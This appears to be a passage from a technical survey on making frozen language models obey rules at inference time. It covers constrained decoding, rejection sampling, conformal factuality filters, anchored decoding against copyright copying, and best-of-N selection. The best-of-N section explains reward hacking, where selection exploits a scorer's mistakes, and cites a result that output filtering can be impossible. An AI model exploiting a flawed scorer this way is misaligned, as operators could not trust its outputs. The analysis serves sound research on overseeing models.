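Other constraints apply to each answer separately. If a model places a flood after a storm and the storm after a drought, it must also place the flood after the drought. In *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) compare two ways to use such rules. A developer can penalize forbidden answers during training, or an operator can correct the model at inference, when it makes predictions.

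The correction subtracts an amount μ from the model's raw score for each forbidden answer, and an infinite μ bans them. Let V be the average probability that the model gives to forbidden answers, and V₀ the share of cases in which the true answer is forbidden because the rule itself is wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that some μ above zero lowers the average log loss exactly when V is greater than V₀. The reduction is at least

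V·(1 − e^(−μ)) − μ·V₀

If V is 0.10 and V₀ is 0.02, setting μ to 1 lowers the loss by at least 0.043. A ban would make the log loss infinite here, because it would give the true answer a probability of zero in 2% of cases. If the rule is never wrong, a ban can only help.

A penalty during training can make the correction pointless. If the developer adds ρ·V to the training loss, V ends up at most 1/ρ above the lowest value that any available model could reach. If that lowest value is zero and ρ is 50, V is at most 0.02, which is no greater than V₀, so no correction at inference can lower the loss further. The penalty can push training toward a less accurate model, but it also reduces overfitting.

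When the rule is never wrong, banning forbidden answers during both training and inference gives the lowest loss. Because the ban removes those answers, the model doesn't have to learn to avoid them and can use its limited capacity to tell the permitted ones apart. A frozen model with the ban applied only at inference can therefore have a higher loss, even though both models obey the rule perfectly. The model trained with the ban might look worse than an ordinary model if the ban were removed at inference.

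### Knowing the group and the outcome

In the lending example, the corrected model and a model trained to predict X make exactly the same decisions, but only the corrected model needs each applicant's group as an input.

This difference can decide which approach is legal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for people of different races or sexes. US law also prohibits practices with an unjustified adverse impact on a protected group, whatever the intent, as Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) explain in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*. An employer could therefore have a legal reason to reduce a difference between groups but be prohibited from using separate thresholds to do it.

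Separate thresholds also make the trade-off easy to see. The fair rule rejects 130 applicants who each have a 69% chance of repaying and approves 130 who each have a 31% chance. A model that predicts X makes the same decisions without anyone having to write down two cut-offs.

A corrector that isn't given group membership can still base decisions on it if the scores reveal it. Each of the four scores in the example occurs in only one group, so a rule that approves 0.97 and 0.31 and rejects the other two reproduces the fair decisions without being given the group. Real scores overlap more between groups, and a corrector without group membership usually has less information to use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes a correction framework that covers equalized odds even when the corrector isn't given group membership.

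Where the law allows a correction and the data exist, it suits the many proprietary tools that courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use to assess risk, as Mishler and colleagues point out. Similarly, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates group-specific thresholds because they work with any classifier already in use.

The recorded outcome can be a problem for both approaches. Mishler and colleagues describe a school district that wants to find students who would fail without a tutor. If tutoring works, some of those students pass and are recorded as successes. In their simulation, 60% of the minority students who needed a tutor already had one, compared with 40% of the majority students. Suppose half of the students who need a tutor and have one pass as a result. A predictor that flags 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded successes in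 both groups satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes. But it flags 59% of the minority students who need a tutor and 66% of the majority students who do.

Training with the constraint on the same records would use the same wrong target. Mishler and colleagues instead correct the existing tool using estimates of what would have happened without tutoring. Those estimates require background data that account for why some students got a tutor and others did not.

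## Can every output be made to obey a checkable rule?

An operator can ban forbidden answers directly, as in Wang and colleagues' correction at inference, if the possible answers fit on a list. A language model has too many possible outputs to list, but it writes them one token at a time. If a program can check unfinished text, a corrector can remove each forbidden token before the model produces it. Engineers use this method, called constrained decoding, to make a frozen model write valid JSON (a standard data format), follow a programming language's grammar or choose from a list of permitted actions. It can make every output obey a rule without any calibration data.

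### Masking forbidden tokens

Suppose a model must reply with a number of one or two digits, and each digit is one token. A finite automaton can represent this rule. It has a fixed set of states, and its current state records everything about the text so far that matters for the rule.

| State | Allowed token | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | any digit | One digit |
| One digit | any digit | Two digits |
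| One digit | end marker | Finished |
| Two digits | end marker | Finished |

For each new token, the decoder follows four steps.

1. Look up the tokens that the current state allows.
2. Mask all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
3. Renormalize, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw a token and move to the next state.

If the model's first-token probabilities are 0.60 for "I", 0.30 for "8" and 0.10 for "7", masking removes "I", and renormalizing raises "8" to 0.75 and "7" to 0.25. If the decoder draws "8", it moves to the state "One digit" and allows another digit or the end marker. After a second digit, it allows only the end marker.

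Masking does not change the model's weights, but it requires the token probabilities at every position. A customer who receives only text therefore depends on the vendor to offer constrained decoding, as OpenAI does in its API (Dang, Song et al., 2026, *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*).

### Every allowed prefix needs an ending

The guarantee holds only if the decoder can complete every prefix it allows. Ordinary decoders allow a token if some valid text, however long, begins with the resulting prefix, but real systems limit the number of tokens. So a JSON decoder can keep opening braces, each of them legal, and reach the limit before it closes them.

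Dang and colleagues solve this by working backward from the finished states to compute which states can finish in one more token, in two, and so on. The decoder then masks any token that leads to a state that can't finish within the remaining tokens. In the number example, a limit of two tokens would rule out a second digit, because the last token must be the end marker. They tested this on function calls, in which a model outputs the name of a function for software to run and the arguments to pass to it. With a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking produced valid JSON in about 95% of cases and the look-ahead version in 100%. Ordinary masking slowed generation by 8% and the look-ahead version by 10%.

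A finite automaton cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so most programming languages need a context-free grammar, whose parser also keeps a stack of open brackets. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) describes a look-ahead decoder for these grammars that produces only valid outputs.

Such grammars cannot express every rule. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) studies models that translate sentences into graphs of their meaning, where a reference may point to a concept the model has not yet introduced. The decoder always keeps one verified ending that fits within the token limit, and departs from it only after verifying another. With a limit of 68 tokens, this decoder produced a valid graph for every test sentence, while ordinary masking did so for 93.5% of them.

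### How masking distorts probabilities

A decoder can produce only valid outputs and still produce them in the wrong proportions. Suppose a model starts with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10%. Only 1% of its continuations after "a" are valid, but all of those after "b" are.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability after masking | Share of the model's valid outputs |
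|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| b | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid output, so masking removes neither, and "a" still comes first 90% of the time. But if the model wrote freely and the operator kept only the valid outputs, 0.9% of all outputs would be valid and start with "a", and 10% would be valid and start with "b". About 8% of the valid outputs (0.009/0.109) would then start with "a". Masking therefore produces these outputs about eleven times too often, and forces each one to continue in a way the model would rarely write.

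The correct probability of a token is proportional to

p(token | text so far) · P(valid ending | text so far, token)

Masking replaces the second factor, the chance of a valid ending, with 1 whenever it is above zero, so it treats a 1% chance as a certainty. If the chance is the same after every allowed token, masking causes no distortion. This chance is hard to estimate because it depends on everything the model might write next.

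### Sampling from the correct distribution

Rejection sampling avoids the estimate by generating a complete output, checking it, and starting again if it is invalid. The accepted outputs have the correct proportions, and the method needs only text and a checker. If each try has a probability p of being valid, the expected number of tries is 1/p, which is about 9 in the example. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the actual number has no upper limit.

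*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up with a method called CARS. After each try, CARS records which tokens were forbidden at each position in the output and removes their probability from future tries, without changing the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. In one example with a simple arithmetic grammar, a single invalid output lets CARS rule out 63% of the model's probability, compared with 9% for a method that excludes only the invalid beginning of that output.

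The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on SQL database queries and molecules. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) repeatedly revises a valid output, and its results approach the correct distribution as it makes more revisions.

| Method | Correct SQL queries | Tries per SQL query | Tries for 100 valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 | 100 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 | 793 |
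| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 | 183 |
| MCMC | 56.9% | 10.00 | 1,000 |

On SQL, correcting the distortion added about five percentage points and took 11% more tries. CARS gains much less when invalid outputs do not share a beginning. For example, if a rule requires a certain token at position 20, each failure eliminates only one of many paths. In a test on files of SQL commands, with the grammar included in the prompt, no exact method obtained 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 tries.

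Sequential Monte Carlo is an approximate alternative that extends several partial outputs in parallel. It weights each one to offset the distortion from masking, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. Dang and colleagues improve its choices with a small model that estimates the chance of a valid ending. With eight parallel outputs, this raised accuracy on their SQL test from 67.2% to 69.1%. With one output, it lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%, because the weights cannot correct a single output. In their timing test on function calls, generation with the small model took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as unconstrained generation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a method that works with any checker and runs faster when the model already fits the rule more closely.

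### Why more tries may not help

The formula 1/p applies to one input, and p can vary greatly between inputs. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are invalid and the operator allows five tries per input. If all inputs are equally difficult, all five tries fail for 0.2⁵ of them, or about 0.03%. But if 20% of the inputs always fail and the rest never do, that 20% will still have no valid output after any number of tries.

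Let π(x) be the probability that a try on input x fails. After k independent tries on each input, the unsolved share is the average of π(x)^k, and by Jensen's inequality

E[π(x)^k] ≥ (E[π(x)])^k

For two or more tries, the two sides are equal only if every input has the same failure rate. Zhang measured the difference with three versions of a small model, each trained on a different number of sentences. Each version made eight tries on each of 1,132 test sentences.

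| Training sentences | Invalid outputs | Unsolved after eight tries | Ratio to independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 10.2% | 13 |
| 1,256 | 33% | 2.5% | 168 |
| 9,057 | 12% | 0.4% | over 100,000 |

The average failure rate became more misleading as the model improved. The unsolved sentences tended to be long, and the best version failed on five, all of which the weakest version had also failed on.

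If failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the unsolved share eventually falls only as k^(−β), where

β = (1 − p̄)·(1/ρ − 1)

Here p̄ is the average failure rate and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same input. For the weakest version, ρ was 0.27, so β is about 1.2. Leaving only 1% of inputs unsolved would take this version about 70 tries, while eight would be enough if failures were independent. Zhang tested the model only up to eight tries, so the 70 is an extrapolation.

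A system that runs out of tries can still obey the rule by returning no answer. If masking is available, the operator can reserve it for outputs that break the rule. When the decoder always picks the most probable token, masking changes nothing before the first forbidden token, so the operator can let the model write freely, check the result, and regenerate with masking from that token on. With the best version of Zhang's model, only 4.4% of outputs needed this.

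### When the checker rejects valid code

The discussion so far has assumed that the checker accepts every valid output, but checkers for unfinished programs often support only part of a programming language, so they reject some valid programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a TypeScript checker that does not support calls to functions defined later in the program. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Even the share of programs that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some constrained runs reached the token or time limit.

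In one case, a model had written "is" and was about to call isPalindrome, a function it would normally have defined later in the program. The checker blocked that name, so the model wrote isNaN instead, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

The researchers then used TOML, a simple format for settings files, because they could write a complete grammar for it and remove features one by one. The table shows how often the output matched the reference exactly.

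| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most because that model made the most syntax errors. Forbidding the space before "=", which is optional and doesn't affect meaning, made the largest model reach its token or time limit in 97% of runs. Forbidding comments had almost no effect on any model. The damage therefore depends on how often the model uses the forbidden feature, which an operator can measure in advance by running the checker on valid outputs that the model wrote without constraints. For Gemma-2-2B, the TypeScript checker rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that compiled.

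Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-32B to write code that the checker accepts reduced the gap on HumanEval from 10.0 to 4.4 percentage points, but this changes the weights.

### Filters learned from a model's mistakes

An operator whose exact checker works only on finished outputs can learn to recognize some failures before an output is finished. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) collect a model's outputs, group the invalid ones by error type, and ask a larger model to write short programs that detect each error in unfinished text. They call these programs prefix filters and keep the ones that catch invalid samples and reject almost no valid ones. During generation, CARS abandons any text that triggers a filter.

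After three rounds of learning from 500 samples each, the share of TypeScript programs by Qwen2.5-1.5B that compiled rose from 16% to 70%. The model also solved 29 of 50 test problems at least once in ten attempts, up from 16. Each program took 914% more tokens, or about ten times as many. Mistakes were concentrated enough that three filters caught 75% of the invalid programs the model wrote without constraints.

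The filters alone do not guarantee valid output, since 30% of the programs still failed to compile. To enforce the rule, the operator can run the compiler on each finished program, and the filters reduce the number it rejects. How well one model's filters work on other models depends on the task. On dialogue summaries that must not reveal private data, a model's filters caught on average 83.4% of its own invalid outputs and 68.1% of other models', because leaking names was the most common error for all of them. On molecules, the figures were 56.7% and 13.9%. A filter can also block another model's valid outputs. One TypeScript filter rejects every answer that begins with blank space. This is harmless for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose answers that begin this way almost never compile, but it would block many valid answers from Gemma3-12B. Because 95% of Gemma3-12B's programs already compiled, it also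 made too few mistakes to learn useful filters from.

### Models that fill in many positions at once

A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in several positions at each step, rather than writing from left to right. Because it chooses each of these tokens separately, masking each position separately does not guarantee a valid output. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that takes the first character from ".1" and the second from "1." produces "..", which is not a number.

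*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) combines the model's probabilities for all positions with an automaton that encodes the rule. At each step, the method draws a complete sequence that obeys the rule, with probability proportional to what the model assigns it at that step. It then keeps some of the tokens and blanks out the rest. The finished output always obeys the rule.

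On a benchmark of function calls in JSON, constraining the output raised the accuracy of the open model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always chose the most probable tokens. When it sampled at random, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, because only 31.2% of its outputs were valid without the constraint. A version of the method that processes different parts of the sequence in parallel added only 4% to the running time. The method can enforce rules expressed as finite automata but not as context-free grammars.

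### Valid form and wrong content

How much enforcing a rule improves accuracy depends on how much of the task the rule covers. Dang and Ermon tested Dream-7B on three other tasks, always choosing the most probable tokens.

| Task | What the rule enforces | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzle | every calculation and the target number | 53.6% | 100% |
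| 4×4 Sudoku | the grid format and the given numbers | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| SQL | the grammar and the names of tables and columns | 52.7% | 53.0% |

In the arithmetic puzzle, any output that obeys the rule is correct. In SQL, the constraint raised the share of valid queries from 72.2% to 100%, but almost none of the additional valid queries gave the right answer.

Output in a valid format can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON. GPT-5.4's output matched the required format in 99.3% of cases, but only 46.9% of its responses were correct in every field. The highest share of correct values for any model was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that constrained decoding changed tool-call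 accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for models whose calls were already well formed.

Restricting a model to a list of permitted actions can make its decisions worse. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave small Qwen3 models a choice of ten tools and the answer "None", which was correct when no tool fitted the request. Restricting the output to these eleven answers improved the choice of tool when one was needed. But compared with free generation, it reduced correct use of "None" in four of six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 percentage points. Compared with models limited to a one-line answer, the restriction corrected 698 wrong responses to requests that no tool fitted, but 545 had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the restriction mostly repaired unreadable output and did not improve judgment.

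If the list had left out "None", the models would have had to call a tool every time, so an operator should check that a rule permits refusal. The operator should also put as much of the requirement as possible into the rule. A rule for an agent that sends email can limit the recipients to an approved list, but a message to an approved recipient can still contain false or harmful text.

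## What can be promised when no exact check exists?

A program can check whether a reply is valid JSON, but no program can reliably decide whether a biography is true, a plan is harmful or a paragraph is too close to a novel. An operator can still limit the expected share of false answers, keep a model close to another model that the operator trusts, or pick whichever of several replies a scoring model rates highest. The first method is only as good as the labels it relies on, the second as the trusted model, and the third as the scoring model.

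### Deleting doubtful claims

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto split a reply into claims, have a model rate its confidence in each, and delete those rated below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on labeled replies so that, on average, at most a share α of the filtered replies still contain a false claim. An empty reply counts as true, so some threshold always meets the limit. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2024), Quach and colleagues instead return a set of replies that contains a correct one with high probability.

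Deleting claims can make a reply useless, especially a mathematical solution, which usually can't lose a step the way a biography can lose a sentence. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) describes two earlier remedies. One is to have a language model rewrite what remains, but it may invent new claims. The other is to use a filter that tracks which claims depend on which others. Neither remedy recovers an answer that has lost most of its content.

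### Choosing among whole answers

Emmenegger and colleagues keep or reject whole answers. GPT-4o rates each claim from 0 to 1 on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, and the product of these ratings is the answer's score. If the ratings were perfectly calibrated, this score would be the probability that the whole answer is true, and a threshold of 0.9 would limit the error rate among kept answers to 10%. Ten claims rated 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60, so the claims in a long answer need higher ratings to pass than those in a short one.

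Real ratings are not that well calibrated, so the threshold has to come from labeled data.

1. For each calibration question, draw 20 answers from the frozen model, score them, and label whether each contains a false claim.
2. For every possible threshold, discard the answers below it, add a fixed refusal such as "I don't know", and calculate the chance that a random draw from what remains returns a false claim.
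3. Wherever a stricter threshold would give a higher chance of error, use that higher value for the looser threshold too.
4. Pick the lowest threshold at which the average of these values meets the limit, with the usual conformal correction.

For a new question, the system draws 20 answers, discards those below the threshold, and picks at random from the remaining answers and the refusal. The refusal has a weight of 0.1, and the 20 answers share the other 0.9 equally, so each has 0.045. The table shows how this might work for one question.

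| Threshold | Answers that pass | Of these, false | Chance of refusing | Chance of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 4 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Very strict | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Moving from the moderate to the strict threshold removes only true answers, so the chance that a remaining answer is false rises. Conformal risk control requires a monotone loss, so the third step records 0.32 for the moderate threshold as well.

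Emmenegger and colleagues prove that the expected share of questions that receive an answer with a false claim is at most α. The proof requires exchangeable questions but assumes nothing about the quality of the ratings. The proof covers a system that draws a fixed number of answers and picks among them. If the system instead keeps drawing until an answer passes, the guarantee holds only as the number of calibration answers per question approaches infinity.

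Another test used a system that stops after 50 failed tries. Error rates stayed within the limit if the system then refused to answer. Under the assumption that it instead gave a false answer each time, error rates exceeded strict limits when the refusal had a small weight.

### How much useful text is lost

In the experiments, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, wrote biographies of 682 people and other entities and attempted 500 mathematics problems. Both the new method and a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept error rates within their limits. Without correction, about 40% of the biographies and 50% of the solutions were free of errors.

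On mathematics, a very high share of the filter's answers were incomplete once the operator required 60% of answers to be free of errors, a loose requirement only about ten percentage points above what the model achieved on its own. The new method lost much less, and the solutions it returned were more often complete as the requirement became stricter. The filter removes claims from all answers fairly evenly, while the new method refuses hard questions and leaves the answers to easy ones uncut.

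On biographies, which method does better depends on how refusals are counted. Among returned answers, a GPT-5.4 judge rated the new method's as more complete and helpful than the filter's under strict limits. When the judge also rated refusals, the filter had the higher average, because the judge scored a heavily cut biography above a refusal. The new method also refuses at least 10% of the time, even when every answer passes.

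The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses, so the error rate among the questions it answers can exceed the limit. Some of the guarantees for AI agents count errors the same way. On biographies, the new method's answers were slightly less likely than the filter's to be entirely true.

Mistakes in the labels also affect the guarantee. GPT-5.4 labeled the biographies by comparing them with Wikipedia articles, so "true" means that GPT-5.4 found support in Wikipedia. Suppose the labeler misses one false answer in five and makes no other mistakes. A measured error rate of 10% then corresponds to a true rate of 12.5%, and more calibration data would not reveal the difference. Better labels would take a lot of work, because calibration used 12,640 biographies (20 answers to each of 632 questions) with a label for every claim.

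### Keeping a model close to a safer one

Copying is even harder to label than truth, because whether a passage infringes copyright depends on context. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) avoids labels by comparing a capable "risky" model that may have memorized protected books with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The method keeps its output within a fixed distance of the safe model's behavior and, within that limit, as close as possible to the risky model's.

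The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution p and the safe model's distribution s, it is

KL(p ‖ s) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/s(y))

which is the average, over text drawn from p, of how much more likely that text is under p than under s, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023 that a model should count as protected if this divergence stays below a budget K for every prompt.

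No one can compute the divergence over all possible replies, but it splits into steps. The probability of a reply is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and

KL(whole reply) = E[Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ s_t)]

where p_t and s_t are the distributions for token t given the text so far. If each step costs at most k_t after every possible beginning, the whole reply costs at most the sum of the k_t. An operator who allows k nats per token and at most T tokens therefore has a total budget of K = kT.

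At each step, the decoder has to find the distribution closest to the risky model's that costs no more than k_t. He and colleagues show that the solution is a weighted geometric mean,

p_t ∝ s_t^(1−w) · r_t^w

where r_t is the risky model's distribution and w is a number between 0 and 1. The decoder searches for the largest w that the budget allows. If the budget is zero, w is 0 and the safe model writes the token. If the two models nearly agree, w is 1 and the risky model writes it unchanged.

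Suppose the risky model has memorized a novel and gives the next word a probability of 0.98, while the safe model gives it 0.02. If all other words are treated as a single alternative, the risky model's distribution diverges from the safe model's by 3.74 nats. With a budget of 1.5 nats, the decoder can raise the word's probability only to 0.56. If the next ten words are all like this one, the chance of copying all ten is 0.3%, compared with 82% under the risky model.

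A fixed allowance for each token wastes budget wherever the models agree, so the actual method saves what it does not spend. The allowance for token t, counting from zero, is

k_t = max(0, (t + 1)·k − nats spent so far − debt)

The debt is the average of the five largest amounts by which the risky model's log-probability for a prompt token exceeds the safe model's. A famous opening line in the prompt creates a large debt, so the safe model writes the first words of the reply. He and colleagues chose this rule because they found that copying usually starts near the beginning of a reply.

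Saving improves the text but weakens protection later in a reply. In the same example, if the first 100 words use 0.1 nats each and there is no debt, the decoder will have saved enough to write about 62 memorized words in a row with the risky model's full probabilities.

### What the budget says about a copied passage

The budget limits the probability of copying only if the safe model finds the passage sufficiently unlikely. Let q be the probability that the safe model produces the passage at some position in the reply. A standard inequality for KL divergence implies that the corrected model produces it there with a probability of at most

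(K + log 2) / log(1/q)

where K is the budget up to the end of the passage. He and colleagues use 1.5 nats per token and 200 tokens as a typical setting, so K is 300 by the end of a reply. The table applies the formula to passages in which the safe model gives every token a probability of 0.02. The last column is for a stricter version of the method, which limits the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities instead of the average logarithm.

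| Position of the passage | Budget by its end | Limit on copying, average version | Limit on copying, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 tokens | 150 | 39% | about 10^−105 |
| Last 100 tokens | 300 | 77% | about 10^−40 |
| Last 50 tokens | 300 | none | none |

The average version's guarantee is therefore weak at a setting that works well in practice. It allows a high chance of copying a long passage and does not limit copying of shorter ones late in the reply. The strict version protects far better against copying long passages. In the experiments, it struck a better balance between fluency and copying than the average version, but a worse balance between factual accuracy and copying. He et al. prefer the average version because courts judge copyright infringement by substantial similarity, not by whether a single word was likely.

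Neither version certifies that a text is legal. The safe model may have learned famous quotations from blog posts in its openly licensed data, and the method then permits them. The researchers also do not consider text that the user pastes into the prompt. Each reply has its own budget, so nothing limits how much of a book someone can collect over many requests.

### How much copying remains

The evidence for protection therefore comes mainly from tests. He and colleagues prompted models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the replies with the real continuations, using six measures of overlap. They then calculated how much of the difference in overlap between the risky and safe models each method removed. The table shows the best results among settings that removed at least 75% of that difference, with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and TinyComma 1.8B, which they trained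 for this purpose, as the safe one. Accuracy is the share of claims in biographies that web searches supported, and an AI judge rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.00 |
| CP-Fuse, which balances the two models | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| MemFree, which blocks listed word sequences | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| RCAD, which disfavors words from a retrieved passage | 0.37 | 3.38 |
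| TokenSwap, which takes common words from the small model | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Instructing the risky model not to reproduce copyrighted text did not reach the 75% level. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which was designed for two equally capable models trained on separate data. Anchored Decoding also had the best accuracy at this level in all five other pairs of models, and generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone. But at the 75% level, up to a quarter of the additional copying can remain. Copying also depends heavily on the budget. In one example from a recent novel, the output began to repeat the original word for word at 15 nats per token, but not at 10.

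The method cannot distinguish a memorized novel from a rare fact, because the risky model gives both a high probability and the safe model gives both a low one. In biographies, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people as the budget grew, but slowly for obscure ones. A more capable safe model reduces this loss of accuracy. The operator also needs the token probabilities of both models, so the method cannot be used with frozen models that return only text. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, the operator needs a slower version that works byte by byte.

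### Picking the best of several replies

An operator who receives only text can still sample several replies and return the one a scoring model rates highest. This method, best-of-N, works for any quality a model can score, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. It resembles the repeated sampling used to enforce an exact rule, except that the scorer can be wrong.

Suppose a frozen model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. The scorer gives correct answers 0.9 and almost all wrong answers 0, but one answer in a thousand is wrong and scores 1. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains a correct answer and no wrong answer that scores 1.

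| Number of answers drawn | Chance of returning a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 30 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Drawing more answers helps at first by making it more likely that one is correct, but eventually it turns up wrong answers that the scorer mistakenly rates above the correct ones. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. An operator who watches only the scores would not notice the problem, because the best score keeps rising.

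Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this problem with two quantities. One is ε, the scorer's typical error, which is the square root of its mean squared error on answers that the frozen model normally produces. The other is the coverage coefficient

C = E[π*(y) / π(y)]

where π is the frozen model's distribution, π* is the better distribution that the operator would like to match, and the average runs over answers from π*. If the good answers make up 1% of the model's output, and π* draws only from them, C is 100. A high value of C therefore means poor coverage.

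A small average error can hide a large error on rare answers. If ε is 0.02 and the whole error falls on 1% of answers, the typical error on those answers is 0.2, and selection may favor exactly these. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there are cases in which the expected quality falls short of the target by at least

¼ · √C · ε

When C is 100 and ε is 0.02, the shortfall is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. No amount of sampling removes it, because the scores lack the information about which answers are good.

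Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. The upper bound on its shortfall has one term that shrinks as C/N and another that grows as √N·ε, so the best N depends on C and ε, which vary between prompts and which the operator usually doesn't know. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, in which case halving it would require reducing the scorer's error by about 65% instead of 50%.

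Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly a high score can favor an answer. It multiplies each answer's original probability by

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where the operator chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. It then accepts or rejects sampled answers in proportion to these weights. In the example, with β at 0.1, λ comes to 0.40. Correct answers become about five times as likely as before and deceptive ones about six times, so the method returns a correct answer 99.4% of the time. Drawing more answers does not change this, because an extra 0.1 in score earns only a slightly larger weight.

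With a suitable β, this method provably matches the lower limit up to a constant factor. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. The operator still has to choose β, and the best value depends on the same unknown quantities.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) disputes part of this analysis. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the scorer's mean squared error but not best-of-N's choice, so mean squared error is an odd way to judge the method. Under another common measure of the scorer's error, best-of-N is optimal. The paper disputes how good best-of-N can be, but it accepts that the method can exploit a scorer's mistakes and proposes a modified version to reduce this reward hacking.

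A better scorer cannot always solve the problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that efficient output filtering is impossible in some settings.

### Selection cannot supply what the model never writes

Even a perfect scorer can choose only among the answers it receives. If a good answer has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples contain one about 0.1% of the time. As with rare failures, a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 3 million samples, and each question needs that many. If the scorer is imperfect and rates one bad answer in every thousand samples at least as high as a good one, those 3 million samples also contain about 3,000 such bad answers. InferenceTimePessimism cannot help, because it would still favor these bad answers, which are far more common than good ones.

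*Best-of-Tails* (2026) explicitly states the same condition, that selection works only if the original model already assigns enough probability to good answers. Emmenegger and colleagues saw the consequence when they tested their method on biographies. When the model knew little about a person, the method could reduce errors only by refusing to answer.

A refusal is one of the few good answers an operator can add from outside the model, because the same refusal fits every question. A correct biography or proof has to come from the model. *Best-of-Tails* describes two ways to make such answers more likely. Developers can fine-tune the model for use with selection, which changes its weights, or an operator can put examples in the prompt, which also works with a frozen model.

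## When is retraining necessary?

If a frozen model almost never produces outputs that satisfy a constraint, its operator may have to retrain it. Four tests, listed roughly in order of effort, can help the operator decide whether retraining is necessary.

1. Find the best rule on the frozen score with labeled data, and check whether it meets the constraint with room for sampling error.
2. Recalibrate the score, separately for each group if the errors differ between groups, and check again.
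3. Fit a new readout, a small model that predicts the right answer from the frozen model's internal representation.
4. Give the same inputs to a stronger model or a human expert.

If the readout succeeds, the representation already contained the information and the weights can stay as they are. If the readout fails but the stronger model or the expert succeeds, the representation has to change, so the operator needs to retrain the model or use a different one. If all of them fail, the system probably needs better inputs, and retraining is unlikely to help. These conclusions can be wrong, because a readout can also fail when it is too simple or has too few labels. An operator who receives only text can't fit a readout and has to start with the stronger model or the expert.

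### What the score allows

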